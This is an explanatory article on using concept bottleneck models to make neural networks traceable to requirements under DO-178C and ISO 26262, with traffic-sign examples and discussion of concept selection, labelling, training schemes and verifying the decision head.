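# Concept bottlenecks as traceable low-level design for neural networks

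## Why trained weights cannot be traced to requirements

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first computes named properties of its input, such as the colour of a traffic light or the shape of a road sign, and then derives its answer from those properties. Machine-learning researchers designed it so that people could question and correct a network in familiar terms. Safety engineers are interested in it because the standards for software in aircraft and cars require traceability, meaning recorded links, in both directions, between each requirement and the part of the design or code that fulfils it. An ordinary neural network has no parts smaller than the whole network to which anyone could usefully attach such links, but a network that computes named properties might have some.

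### Requirements, code and the links between them

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which an international committee completed in 2011. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument behind it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DO-178C grades software from Level A, where misbehaviour could have the worst effect on an aircraft, to Level E, which has no objectives. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, uses the opposite order, from Automotive Safety Integrity Level A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Under both standards, developers work from broad requirements towards code in recorded steps.

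In an invented example, the system requirement is that a car warns the driver before the tank runs dry. The engineers derive a high-level requirement from this, which states what the software must do: light the low-fuel lamp when less than five litres remain. Programming this requires further choices, because fuel sloshes when the car turns and makes the sensor reading jump. The engineers record these choices as low-level requirements: read the sensor ten times a second, average the last hundred readings, switch the lamp on when the average falls below 5.0 litres, and switch it off only when the average rises above 6.0. A programmer turns these into a few lines of code. A tester then feeds in averages of 4.9, 5.5 and 6.1 litres, in that order, and checks that the lamp comes on, stays on and goes off.

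DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*). The matching step in ISO 26262 is unit design, which also comes directly before the code. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the standard's software part as a V that runs from software safety requirements through architectural design to "software unit design and implementation", then back up through unit testing and integration testing to verification of the safety requirements.

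A trace is often simple. In Aravantinos and Diehl's example, it is a comment above a function that identifies the requirement the function implements. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that DO-178C also expects each requirement to be traceable to the lines of code, the test cases for those lines and the test results. Larger systems need longer chains of links. *Why and How Your Traceability Should Evolve* (2020) describes one for a braking system that helps avoid collisions. A safety analyst records the hazard that a transmission delay makes the car detect an object late. A colleague writes a safety goal about latency and links it to a software interface. That interface is linked to a relative-velocity signal, which one component computes and the brake controller reads. An engineer who later wants to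 change the signal's timing can follow the links back to the risk of a collision.

Aravantinos and Diehl call traces a pragmatic stand-in for a proper argument, useful because they force people to think about why each piece of code exists. Traces do not prove that the code is right, but in practice they expose two kinds of fault. The first is code with no matching requirement, such as a branch in the lamp function that keeps the lamp dark in freezing weather when no requirement mentions the weather. The branch may be left-over code, or it may be an unwanted function that could strand a driver. The second is a requirement with no code linked to it. If this happens to the requirement that the lamp flash when the sensor fails, somebody probably forgot to write the code. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) likewise say that every line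 should be there for a reason and that the code should address every requirement.

The scheme allows for design decisions that come from no higher requirement, such as the 6.0-litre threshold in the lamp example, which an engineer chose to stop the lamp flickering. DO-178C has developers declare such "derived" requirements and pass them to the safety assessment. As a second check for unwanted function, it has them measure structural coverage by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and looking for code that no test exercised.

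### What training does to the chain

A high-level requirement might be that the software identifies pedestrians. Salay and colleagues see no difficulty at this level, since engineers can state the requirement and link it to the hazard of hitting someone. The difficulty comes at the next level down, where engineers must specify what recognising a pedestrian consists of. Salay and colleagues suggest a partial rule, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false alarms. But no list of rules is enough to identify pedestrians from pixels. Aravantinos and Diehl think this is to be expected, because engineers turn to neural networks when they have failed to divide a task into pieces precise enough to program. This has happened above all in computer vision, where networks outperformed decades of hand-made decompositions. On this view, the low-level requirement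 is missing before training begins.

To train a neural network, engineers collect labelled examples, choose an architecture (the sequence of layers the input passes through) and define a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs, to reduce the loss over the examples. Nobody sets an individual weight to meet a particular requirement. The training set takes the place of the specification, as Salay and colleagues observe, and it is necessarily incomplete.

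A neural network still has source code, and its lines can still be traced to requirements, but this reveals very little about what the network does. The code multiplies and adds numbers, and much the same code would run a network that sorted photographs of birds. As Gariel and colleagues point out, the network's function lies in its parameters, so a useful trace would have to reach the weights.

A small network shows why trained weights cannot be traced to requirements. Let the inputs be $x_m$, let one hidden layer compute $h_j = \max(0, \sum_m W_{jm} x_m)$, and let the score for output $i$, which might be "pedestrian" or "cyclist", be $y_i = \sum_j V_{ij} h_j$. The weight $W_{jm}$ enters every score for which $V_{ij}$ is not zero, which after ordinary training means practically all of them. It also drops out of the calculation for any input that leaves $h_j$ at zero. An accurate trace would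 therefore link $W_{jm}$ to every requirement, under conditions that change with each image, which would not help anyone sort the weights. Durand and colleagues make the same point about models with millions of parameters. They contrast these models with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, whose parameters engineers derive from physics or from requirements.

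Aravantinos and Diehl consider having software automatically link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but reject the idea because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron. A reviewer who followed such a link would understand neither end of it. Even a successful interpretation might not last. Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on a slightly different training set can rearrange a network's internal structure arbitrarily, so the interpretation would have to be redone after every update.

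Traces are meant to expose unwanted functions and missing ones, but a reviewer can find neither fault by reading trained weights. If a pedestrian detector responds partly to zebra crossings, that unwanted function is spread over the same weights as the wanted one, with no separate lines of code to inspect. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the weight matrices are still the same size and show no visible gap. Structural coverage does not reveal these faults either. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an earlier finding that a single randomly picked input could exercise 100% of the code. They conclude that mapping trained parameters to specific functions is "practically impossible".

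That verdict, like the others here, partly reflects how poorly people could interpret networks between 2017 and 2023, and better interpretability tools could soften it. But even a reviewer who understood a weight perfectly would still need a low-level requirement to compare it with, and those tools would not supply one.

*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) lists three places where traces from safety requirements might end instead: at a "safety cage" around the opaque network, in the training and test examples, or inside a human-interpretable model of the network. Aravantinos and Diehl mostly chose the data. They substitute the training set, the architecture and the training settings for low-level requirements, and propose that engineers justify each new version of the network by its improvement on the last. The SAFECOMP 2019 conference rejected their paper, and one reviewer objected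 that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. The objection seems right, because a link from a requirement to a photograph records what the engineers wanted the network to learn, and the network may have learned something else. Other workflows leave the weights untraced and rely on low criticality or on statistical testing of the whole network. The concept bottleneck is closest to the human-interpretable model, but engineers build the interpretable part into the network from the start.

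### A network in two functions

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name, though they credit the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals. They write the network as two functions, one after the other:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}), \qquad g: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^k, \quad f: \mathbb{R}^k \to \mathbb{R}.$$

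Here $x$ is the raw input, such as the $d$ pixel values of an image. The vector $c$ holds the true values of $k$ concepts, which are named properties that a person can check in the input. The concept predictor $g$ produces $\hat{c}$, the network's predictions of those values, and the decision head $f$ produces the final output $\hat{y}$. In one experiment, $x$ was a knee x-ray, $c$ held ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and $y$ was the severity of arthritis. In another, $x$ was a photograph of a bird, $c$ held 112 attributes such as wing colour, and $y$ was one of 200 species. Training needs examples with labels for both $c$ and $y$, and engineers can train the two functions separately or together.

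A network is a concept bottleneck only if $f$ receives $\hat{c}$ and nothing else. Many networks predict concepts without meeting this condition. For example, a network with separate branches for concepts and the decision can predict a bone spur correctly without using that prediction in the decision. Koh and colleagues note that editing a concept in such a network leaves the decision unchanged. For the same reason, an assessor would learn nothing about the decision from a requirement attached to that concept.

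In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) proposed using this structure for traceability, to their knowledge for the first time, and tried it on a traffic-sign classifier. In general terms, engineers would attach requirements to the concepts $c$, check $f$ separately against those requirements, and test $g$ one concept at a time. The weights inside $g$ remain untraced because training sets them as in any other network, so the account above still applies to them.

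PyC Team's tutorial *Concept Bottleneck Models* illustrates the split with a driving example. A car approaches a junction and must stop or continue. The network computes four yes-or-no concepts: the light on the car's lane is green, another car is in the intersection, an ambulance is visible, and an ambulance is approaching at right angles. Suppose the requirement is that the car stops whenever an ambulance is approaching at right angles. With the split, this requirement can be traced to the fourth concept, and $f$ has only $2^4 = 16$ possible inputs. A reviewer can list all sixteen and confirm that the eight with an approaching ambulance lead to "stop". Four of those eight are contradictory, with an ambulance approaching but none visible, but $f$ must also output "stop" for them because $g$ can make mistakes.

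The listing works only for hard concepts, which reach $f$ as yes or no. Soft concepts are scores or probabilities, so the possible inputs form a continuum. Even with hard concepts, the list doubles with each added concept, so ten concepts give 1,024 combinations and the 112 bird attributes give about $5 \times 10^{33}$. For the birds, however, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as $f$, so a reviewer can still see how strongly each attribute counts towards each species. Most of the network was in $g$, a large image network that they had adapted to the task.

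So $g$ has to be checked by testing. Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy, which is how closely $\hat{c}$ matches $c$ on images that the network has not seen. When they trained $g$ on its own, the average error on the bird attributes was 3.4%, or nearly four wrong values per photograph across 112 attributes. They also warn that a skewed test set can make a model that relies on spurious correlations look better than it is. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives reason to take this warning seriously. It examined which parts of the input the concept predictions depended on and found that those parts did not correspond meaningfully to the concepts.

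A requirement on a concept can count as a low-level requirement for $f$, because a programmer could write the sixteen-row table as ordinary code without further information, as DO-178C's definition requires. Nobody can write code for $g$ from "output yes when an ambulance is approaching at right angles", so Aravantinos and Diehl's argument still applies to that half of the network. There, the engineers have gained a smaller task with its own name and error rate. Durand and colleagues would doubt that this is worthwhile, since they argue that restricting developers to interpretable models gives up performance, and with it some of the safety that machine learning could bring.

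If a requirement mentions ambulances and the list of concepts does not, a reviewer can find the omission on paper before training. The reviewer can also find any concept that $f$ uses but no requirement mentions. The reviewer cannot see either fault inside $g$, and the predicted values may also carry information beyond their names, which researchers call leakage. An ambulance output that responds to any flashing blue light would pass every review of the concept list and of $f$, and only a test such as one with a police car would reveal the fault.

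## Choosing the concepts

### Whether the task can be divided

Engineers can design a concept layer only if they can divide the task into named parts. Aravantinos and Diehl, however, hold that engineers turn to neural networks when they have failed to divide a task this way. They argue that if engineers could divide it into subproblems, they could also program each one by hand. On their view, a typical network task also has no software architecture, meaning no set of components with defined interfaces.

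The last step does not follow. An engineer can specify a component that takes a photograph of a road sign and outputs whether the sign is triangular, and can check its answers against photographs, without knowing how to program it. This specification defines an interface and a requirement on it, and training can produce the component. Aravantinos and Diehl partly allow for this. They call methods that mix deep learning with expert knowledge promising for safety-critical systems because such methods give engineers more control over what a network learns.

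How well this reply works depends on the task. It works unusually well for road signs, because the authorities designed them from a small set of shapes, colours and symbols. A round white German sign with a red border and the digits 5 and 0 is a 50 km/h limit, whatever else the photograph shows. The concepts define the class, so engineers can write the decision head as a table before training.

No specification defines what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers could name "head", "two legs" and "upright posture" as concepts, but a person in a wheelchair is not upright, a person behind a parked van may show only a head, and a shop-window dummy has all three. These concepts are evidence of a pedestrian but do not define one. The engineers would therefore also have to train the decision head on examples, and they would have no complete table to check it against. Much of the objection therefore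 still holds for pedestrians.

### From the input domain to a list

When the task does divide, engineers can choose the concepts in four steps. They analyse the input domain, list candidate concepts, check that the candidates separate the classes, and check that people can label each candidate consistently.

Aravantinos and Diehl offer a tool for the first step, the "domain coverage model", though they devised it for a different purpose, to justify each image in a training set. A requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban context" is too broad to justify individual images, since every image in the set would trace to it. They therefore break the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and trace each image to a part. If too many images trace to one part, it is too coarse to justify anything, but if too few do, the model is too fine and the engineers will never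 cover it. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few", and accept that engineers may find the right level of detail only after collecting some data. Breaking down the domain can also expose misunderstandings, for example over whether a highway inside city limits counts as urban.

The same breakdown can produce candidate concepts. For road signs, the domain is the catalogue of signs in the countries where the car will drive, together with conditions such as snow, stickers and darkness. Engineers can list every visible feature that distinguishes one sign in the catalogue from another. The conditions usually do not become concepts, but they determine which photographs the engineers need to test each concept.

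### Distance between classes

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) works through the next steps for German traffic signs. In a modular concept model, engineers train a small network, or module, for each concept independently of the others. Together, the modules form the concept predictor $g$, and a simple aggregation method serves as the decision head $f$. The photographs came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign. Heidemann and colleagues extended an earlier list to 43 concepts (the equal numbers are a coincidence): four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols.

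Each class then corresponds to a row of 43 zeros and ones. The Hamming distance between two classes $a$ and $b$ is the number of concepts on which their rows differ:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{43} \left| c_j^{(a)} - c_j^{(b)} \right|.$$

At distance 0, no decision head could use the concepts to tell the two classes apart. At distance 1, one wrong concept value turns one class into the other. Engineers can compute these distances from the table alone, before training any module.

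The calculation revealed a problem with the Yield sign, a white triangle with a red border and no symbol. Most German warning signs have the same triangle and border plus one symbol, so 14 of the 15 other triangular classes were at distance 1 from Yield. Children crossing was at distance 2. If a module missed the bicycle on a bicycle warning, the remaining values would match the Yield row exactly. Heidemann and colleagues considered this kind of error potentially hazardous for an automated car.

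The list had left out that the Yield triangle points down. To fix the problem, they replaced "triangular" with two concepts, one for triangles pointing up and one for triangles pointing down. This made 44 concepts and added 2 to the distance between Yield and every other triangular sign, so the 14 distances of 1 became 3. If the network fails to detect the bicycle on a bicycle warning, the resulting concepts are now at a distance of 2 from Yield and 1 from the correct row. They are also at a distance of 1 from the 13 other warning signs with a single symbol, so the output would probably still be a warning sign but might be the wrong one.

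Pedestrians and Children crossing stayed at distance 1. Heidemann and colleagues thought that confusing these two would probably not affect safety, but left the final judgement to whoever knows how the car uses the network's output. A distance therefore has to be considered together with the hazard that confusing the pair would create. An assessor would want to see a recorded reason for every pair left at distance 1.

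To check whether the split made a practical difference, Heidemann and colleagues randomly flipped up to about 5% of the correct concept values for held-out photographs and passed the results to several decision heads. With the original list, accuracy on Yield fell noticeably faster than on other classes, whichever head they used. Training the heads on values with 5% errors made most other classes more robust but barely helped Yield, and sometimes made it worse. With the split triangle, accuracy on Yield fell much less, and the other classes hardly changed. The test needs no trained modules, so engineers can easily repeat it for every version of the list. However, it assumes that errors are random, whereas snow on a real sign would affect several concepts at once.

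Next, Heidemann and colleagues trained a module for each of the 44 concepts. The modules' mean balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without the concept, was 97.55%. Individual modules ranged from 83.33% for the arrow pointing to the bottom left to almost 100% for the word "stop". They compared three ways of predicting the class from the concept values. A nearest-centroid classifier picks the class whose row in the table is closest to the predicted values. A decision tree applies a learned sequence of tests to the concept values, and a random forest combines many such trees.

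| Aggregation method | Class accuracy, hard concepts | Class accuracy, soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 96.01% | 97.66% |
| Decision tree | 96.27% | 96.10% |
| Random forest | 96.53% | 97.04% |

The nearest-centroid head, the simplest method, gave the best result, 97.66%. This is convenient for traceability because the head has no trained parameters, and its centroids are the rows that the engineers wrote. But it did so only with soft concepts. With hard concepts it came last, perhaps because whole-number distances often tie, as they do for the missed bicycle. A weak bicycle score from soft concepts can break such a tie.

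Separate modules also let the engineers improve one concept without changing the others. Heidemann and colleagues picked four weak modules and added photographs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections wherever these contained the symbol. An ordinary classifier would have needed one merged dataset with matching classes, and a single network for all 44 concepts would have needed a label for each concept on every new image. Balanced accuracy on the German test photographs rose from 91.05% to 95.52% for the exclamation mark and from 84.45% to 89.17% for the bottom-left arrow. It rose by about three points for the left curve and two for the roundabout arrow. Only the gain for the exclamation mark exceeded one standard deviation across ten training runs, and the test set held only 60 to 90 positive examples of each of the other three symbols. Overall class accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%.

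The gain is small, but the other 40 modules did not change, so their test results remain valid. In a network with shared weights, retraining for one concept could affect all the others. Heidemann and colleagues acknowledge that traffic signs are a simple case and call for trials on harder tasks.

### Concepts that always occur together

Class distance treats each concept as a separate piece of evidence. That assumption fails when two concepts nearly always appear together, because a network can then predict one from the other. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) studies this on the same traffic signs. In the German data, a sign is octagonal exactly when it carries the word "stop". A module for "octagonal" that detects the word instead of the outline would make no errors on any test set drawn from those photographs.

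Testing whether a network distinguishes two such concepts requires images that show one without the other. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher split the test images for each pair into dependent samples, where both concepts are present or both absent, and independent samples, where only one is present. They could compute accuracy on both subsets only if each subset had at least one positive and one negative example of each concept. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs of traffic-sign concepts met this condition, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether a network has learned two concepts or one for the other 885 pairs.

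Even the 18 testable pairs were hard to interpret. The digits 1 and 2 were the most strongly correlated pair, with a coefficient of 0.64. The predictions for 2 were less accurate on independent samples, which suggested that the network was using the 1 to predict the 2. But when the researchers edited the digits out of photographs, removing the 1 barely changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. They suspect more complex correlations, possibly with features not on the list.

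This matters for the Yield repair too. In the German data, a triangle points down exactly when the sign is a Yield sign, so the new module could learn "triangle with an empty middle" and ignore the orientation. If it did, a warning sign with a snow-covered symbol would activate the "pointing down" output, and much of the extra distance would be lost in the case it was meant for. The error-injection test would not reveal this because it flips values at random, but testing the module on a few photographs of blank triangles pointing up would.

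Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher generated 10,000-image datasets of 3D shapes and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared together. They then tested the networks on images in which the two shapes were independent. The torus predictions stayed accurate at every correlation, but the icosphere predictions deteriorated once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere, because the network had learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. The problem did not show up on a standard test set, which had the same correlation as the training data.

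Correlation also reduced accuracy on concepts outside the pair. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders dropped to 80.7%, probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned properly. Training a separate network for each concept recovered 18.3 points of the lost accuracy. This supports using modules, but it did not reliably help the correlated pair itself. To help the pair, the researchers gave more weight during training to images with only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method cannot work at a correlation of exactly 1, as with "octagonal" and "stop", because no such images exist. Engineers then have to make or collect some, or merge the two concepts and stop claiming that they are separate.

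Later work has tried to separate correlated concepts after training. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method that pushes the internal directions for different concepts closer to right angles with each other. Correlation can also help, since interventions in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) improved accuracy more when the concepts were more strongly correlated. But a requirement on "octagonal" is of little use for tracing if the output attached to it responds to lettering.

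### Labels from people and from machines

Finally, people must be able to label each concept consistently. Labeling traffic signs takes almost no work, because every photograph of a Yield sign can use the labels in the Yield row of the table. These labels describe the sign's design and may not match the photograph. For example, the label is still "bicycle" when snow covers the bicycle. Before setting a requirement for how often a module must find a symbol, engineers need to decide whether its label means that the symbol is part of the sign's design or that it is visible in the photograph.

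Other domains have no table to copy from. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) says the bird attributes used by Koh and colleagues are very noisy, because a single non-expert labelled each one and had to distinguish, for example, "red belly" from "rufous belly". One precaution is to have several people label the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the concept needs a sharper definition or should be dropped, because no test can show that a module is more reliable than its labels.

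Labelling by hand is expensive, so many researchers now use vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text and can be used to check whether a phrase fits a picture. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of three such models with reference labels from people. It measured precision, which falls when a model marks concepts that are absent, and recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are present. On the bird photographs, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrity faces, the best model, LLaVA, reached only 0.69 and 0.67. On computer-generated images of coloured shapes, the best was CLIP, with 0.32 and 0.30.

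The last result is surprising, because the concepts were colours and basic shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images were too unlike the models' training data. Good labels in one domain did not ensure good labels in another, so engineers would have to measure the quality of machine labels on their own images.

The accuracy of the final answer does not reveal bad concepts. On the coloured shapes, one network trained on machine labels scored 0.96 on its task, against 0.99 for a network trained on human labels. Its concept score was 0.31, against 0.99. Debole and colleagues also scored the networks for leakage, which can help explain such gaps. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how extreme the mismatch can be. They study networks in which engineers add a concept layer to a pretrained model. Let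 $a$ be the model's internal activations, and replace the concepts with random mixtures of them, $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix and $\sigma$ is an invertible function. If the activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace with basis $U$, and there are at least $m$ "concepts", the decision head can recover them exactly:

$$a = U (PU)^{\dagger} \sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The head can then classify as the original model did, with full accuracy and meaningless concepts. The construction relies on soft values, since a yes-or-no threshold has no inverse.

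Schmalwasser and colleagues also distinguish random labelling errors, which can cancel out over many images, from systematic ones, which teach the network the wrong concept. For example, a labeller that marks "clouds" whenever it marks "sky" creates a correlation that may not exist in the photographs. They also warn that when concepts are learned on a separate dataset, the same concept may look different there. They train a simple classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and expect larger concept errors if it succeeds. Engineers who learn concepts from foreign traffic signs could run the same check.

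Newer labelling models sometimes do better. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a vision-language model from 2026 labelled AI-generated images. On four of the five experiments with three human annotators, it agreed with an individual annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. On the fifth, its agreement with the annotators was 0.49, compared with 0.79 among the annotators themselves. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found that labels improved when the model first saw 25 example images of the concept. Both papers still used human labels as the standard for comparison. *PriCBMs* (2026) instead had three vision-language models rate the quality of its machine-generated concepts. Using three raters is better than using one, but they may share the weaknesses of the model that proposed the concepts, so an assessor could give such a score little weight.

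A small number of human labels may be enough for training. A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), used 340 labelled images per dataset, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. Its method places every image in the internal space of a vision-language model and predicts the concepts of a new image from nearby labelled ones. It also estimates its uncertainty, which engineers can use to choose which concepts to label next. On the coloured shapes, the concept score ($F_1$, which combines precision and recall) was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the best network trained on machine labels alone. On the faces, it rose from 0.58 to 0.69, but a network trained on all the human labels reached 0.77. The method reduces the number of human labels needed for training, but engineers still need enough of them to test each concept, including the rare ones.

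Machines can propose the concepts as well as label them. Many systems ask a language model which features would identify each class, but Debole and colleagues (2025) note that some of the suggested features are irrelevant or not visible, yet still influence decisions. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from thousands of unnamed patterns inside a pretrained network. It builds a concept set by repeatedly adding the pattern that best explains the remaining differences between a small model's outputs and those of a black-box "teacher". On five of six image datasets, the resulting sets were 16 to 60 times smaller than the full collection of active patterns, with little or no loss of accuracy relative to the teacher. An automated system then names the selected patterns.

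This reverses the order that traceability needs, because a concept is named only after it has been found, and any requirement comes later still. Stammer and colleagues state that they select concepts for matching the teacher, not for being correct, so a teacher that relies on a shortcut passes it on. They want a person to check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts. Engineers could then use the method to check their own list of concepts. A selected pattern that matches nothing on the list would point either to a feature they forgot or to a shortcut in the data.

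## Building and training the network around the concepts

Once engineers have a list of concepts and labelled images, they must decide how to train the concept predictor $g$ and the decision head $f$, what form the concept values should take, and what kind of function $f$ should be. Each choice affects how much a reviewer can learn about the whole network by checking $f$ against the requirements.

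### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, engineers train $g$ to predict the concepts from images, and separately train $f$ to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only in operation, when $f$ starts to receive predictions instead of labels. In sequential training, engineers train $g$ first, freeze it, and then train $f$ on its predictions. In joint training, they train both parts at once by minimising a combined loss:

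$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The outer sum runs over the training examples $i$. The task loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the final answer, each concept loss $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept losses count relative to the task loss. Suppose a change to $g$ would lower the task loss by 0.05 but raise the concept losses by 0.1 in total. This lowers the combined loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5, so training will tend to make the change.

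As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. With 0.01 on the x-rays, the predicted concept values no longer matched the clinical findings well, and replacing them with the true values made the final answers slightly worse.

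Independent training is the best scheme for traceability because a reviewer can approve $f$ before $g$ exists, and retraining $g$ later does not affect that approval. However, $f$ is trained only on correct concept values. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a train-test mismatch and presents sequential training as a compromise. If $g$ often misses the bicycle symbol, a sequentially trained $f$ can learn to rely on it less. But this ties $f$ to one version of $g$, so engineers would have to retrain or at least retest $f$ after every update to $g$. Training $f$ on labels with artificial errors, as Heidemann and colleagues did, falls between independent and sequential training.

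Joint training weakens the trace most, because the task loss also changes the weights inside $g$. Suppose $f$ would recognise photographs of bicycle warnings better if their "red border" score rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Training can produce this shift, and the score would then carry information about bicycles as well as borders. A test of concept accuracy would not detect the change, since both scores count as "yes". Engineers may accept this risk because joint training can be more accurate. It was more accurate on the birds, but on the x-rays it only matched sequential training.

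### Scores or yes-or-no values

With hard concepts, a threshold $\theta$ turns each score into yes or no before it reaches $f$. Costa de Araujo and colleagues do this in their traffic-sign classifier, which they train sequentially. A requirement such as "if the sign is octagonal and carries the word 'stop', output Stop" can then be applied as written. With soft concepts, the engineers must also specify what $f$ should do when the score for "octagonal" is 0.4.

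The threshold is a design decision that needs a recorded reason. If missing an ambulance is much worse than a false alarm, the engineers might set $\theta$ at 0.2 for the ambulance concept and leave it at 0.5 for the others. Thresholds discard information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". They also make joint training harder, because a small change in the score usually leaves the yes-or-no value unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust $g$.

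Soft concepts can be probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, or logits, the unbounded raw scores from which a network computes probabilities. Koh and colleagues passed logits to $f$ in their sequential and joint bird classifiers. A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a logit of 8 to 0.9997. Both indicate that the concept is present, but in a linear head the second has four times the effect of the first, so a reviewer who knows only that the concept is present does not know how much it affects the output. Koh and colleagues also tried probabilities in the joint bird classifier, which made it less accurate. They suspect that squashing the scores made training harder.

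Hard concepts are the better default for traceability. Probabilities are still workable because they lie between 0 and 1, and a reviewer can use those bounds when checking $f$. Logits have no bounds unless the engineers add them.

### Choosing a head that can be checked

A reviewer could list all sixteen combinations of the four concepts in the junction example. Even when hard, the 43 traffic-sign concepts have $2^{43}$ combinations, or about 8.8 trillion. A computer that checked a million per second would need more than three months, and it would have to start again whenever the engineers changed $f$.

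Nearly all these combinations describe impossible signs, such as one that is round, square and octagonal at once. Costa de Araujo and colleagues sort their concepts into five groups (main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol) and note that the groups make it possible to define constraints. Suppose engineers allow exactly one of the four main colours, exactly one of the four shapes, at most one of the two border colours and at most three of the 25 symbols, with no restriction on the eight digits. The number of combinations falls to

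$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2^8 \times 2{,}626 \approx 32 \text{ million},$$

where 2,626 is the number of ways to choose up to three symbols. The same computer could check these in about half a minute.

However, $g$ can still produce an impossible combination, such as two shapes, if it judges each concept separately. The engineers must therefore enforce the constraints in the running system, or the check will have covered fewer than four in every million possible inputs. They could make $g$ choose the highest-scoring shape, or they could reject any contradictory combination before it reaches $f$. Rejection seems safer because a contradiction is a sign that $g$ has made a mistake, but it needs its own requirement for what the car does when it has no answer.

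Further checks on the head depend on its type. Heidemann and colleagues suggest fixed rules where the mapping from concepts to classes is clear, and a trained classifier where it is more complex. Fixed rules are easiest to verify because they are ordinary code that a reviewer can trace and test line by line.

A decision tree can also be read directly. Each path from the root to a final answer is a list of conditions, such as "triangular: yes, bicycle: no". A reviewer can confirm that the network never outputs Priority road for a triangular sign by checking that every path ending in Priority road excludes triangles. The work grows with the number of paths, not the number of concept combinations. A random forest loses much of this advantage because no single path decides its answer.

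Some newer trees are also harder to read than they look. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes an earlier "soft" tree in which every node receives all the concepts and every endpoint contributes to the answer. The paper's new design gives each node a small set of concepts and multiplies the branch probabilities along the path to each class. This shortens the list of concepts behind each class score. But the model picks the class with the highest score, so a concept on a different path can still change the answer by raising another class's score. The tree also comes from clustering images in the internal space of a vision-language model, so engineers would have to justify each branch after the fact.

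A linear layer gives class $a$ the score $s_a = b_a + \sum_j w_{aj} c_j$, where the weights $w_{aj}$ and the offset $b_a$ come from training. Let the requirement be that class $a$ beats class $b$ whenever every concept in a set $S$ is present. The smallest lead that $a$ can have over $b$ is

$$m = (b_a - b_b) + \sum_{j \in S} (w_{aj} - w_{bj}) + \sum_{j \notin S} \min(0,\, w_{aj} - w_{bj}).$$

The last sum assumes the worst case, in which every other concept that favours $b$ is present and every other concept that favours $a$ is absent. If $m$ is positive, the requirement holds for every combination it applies to, and checking this takes only a few dozen additions. The result also holds if the other concepts are probabilities, because a linear function then reaches its extremes when each input is 0 or 1. It fails for logits because they are unbounded. The same method works for the nearest-centroid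 head, since the difference between two squared distances is also linear in the concept values.

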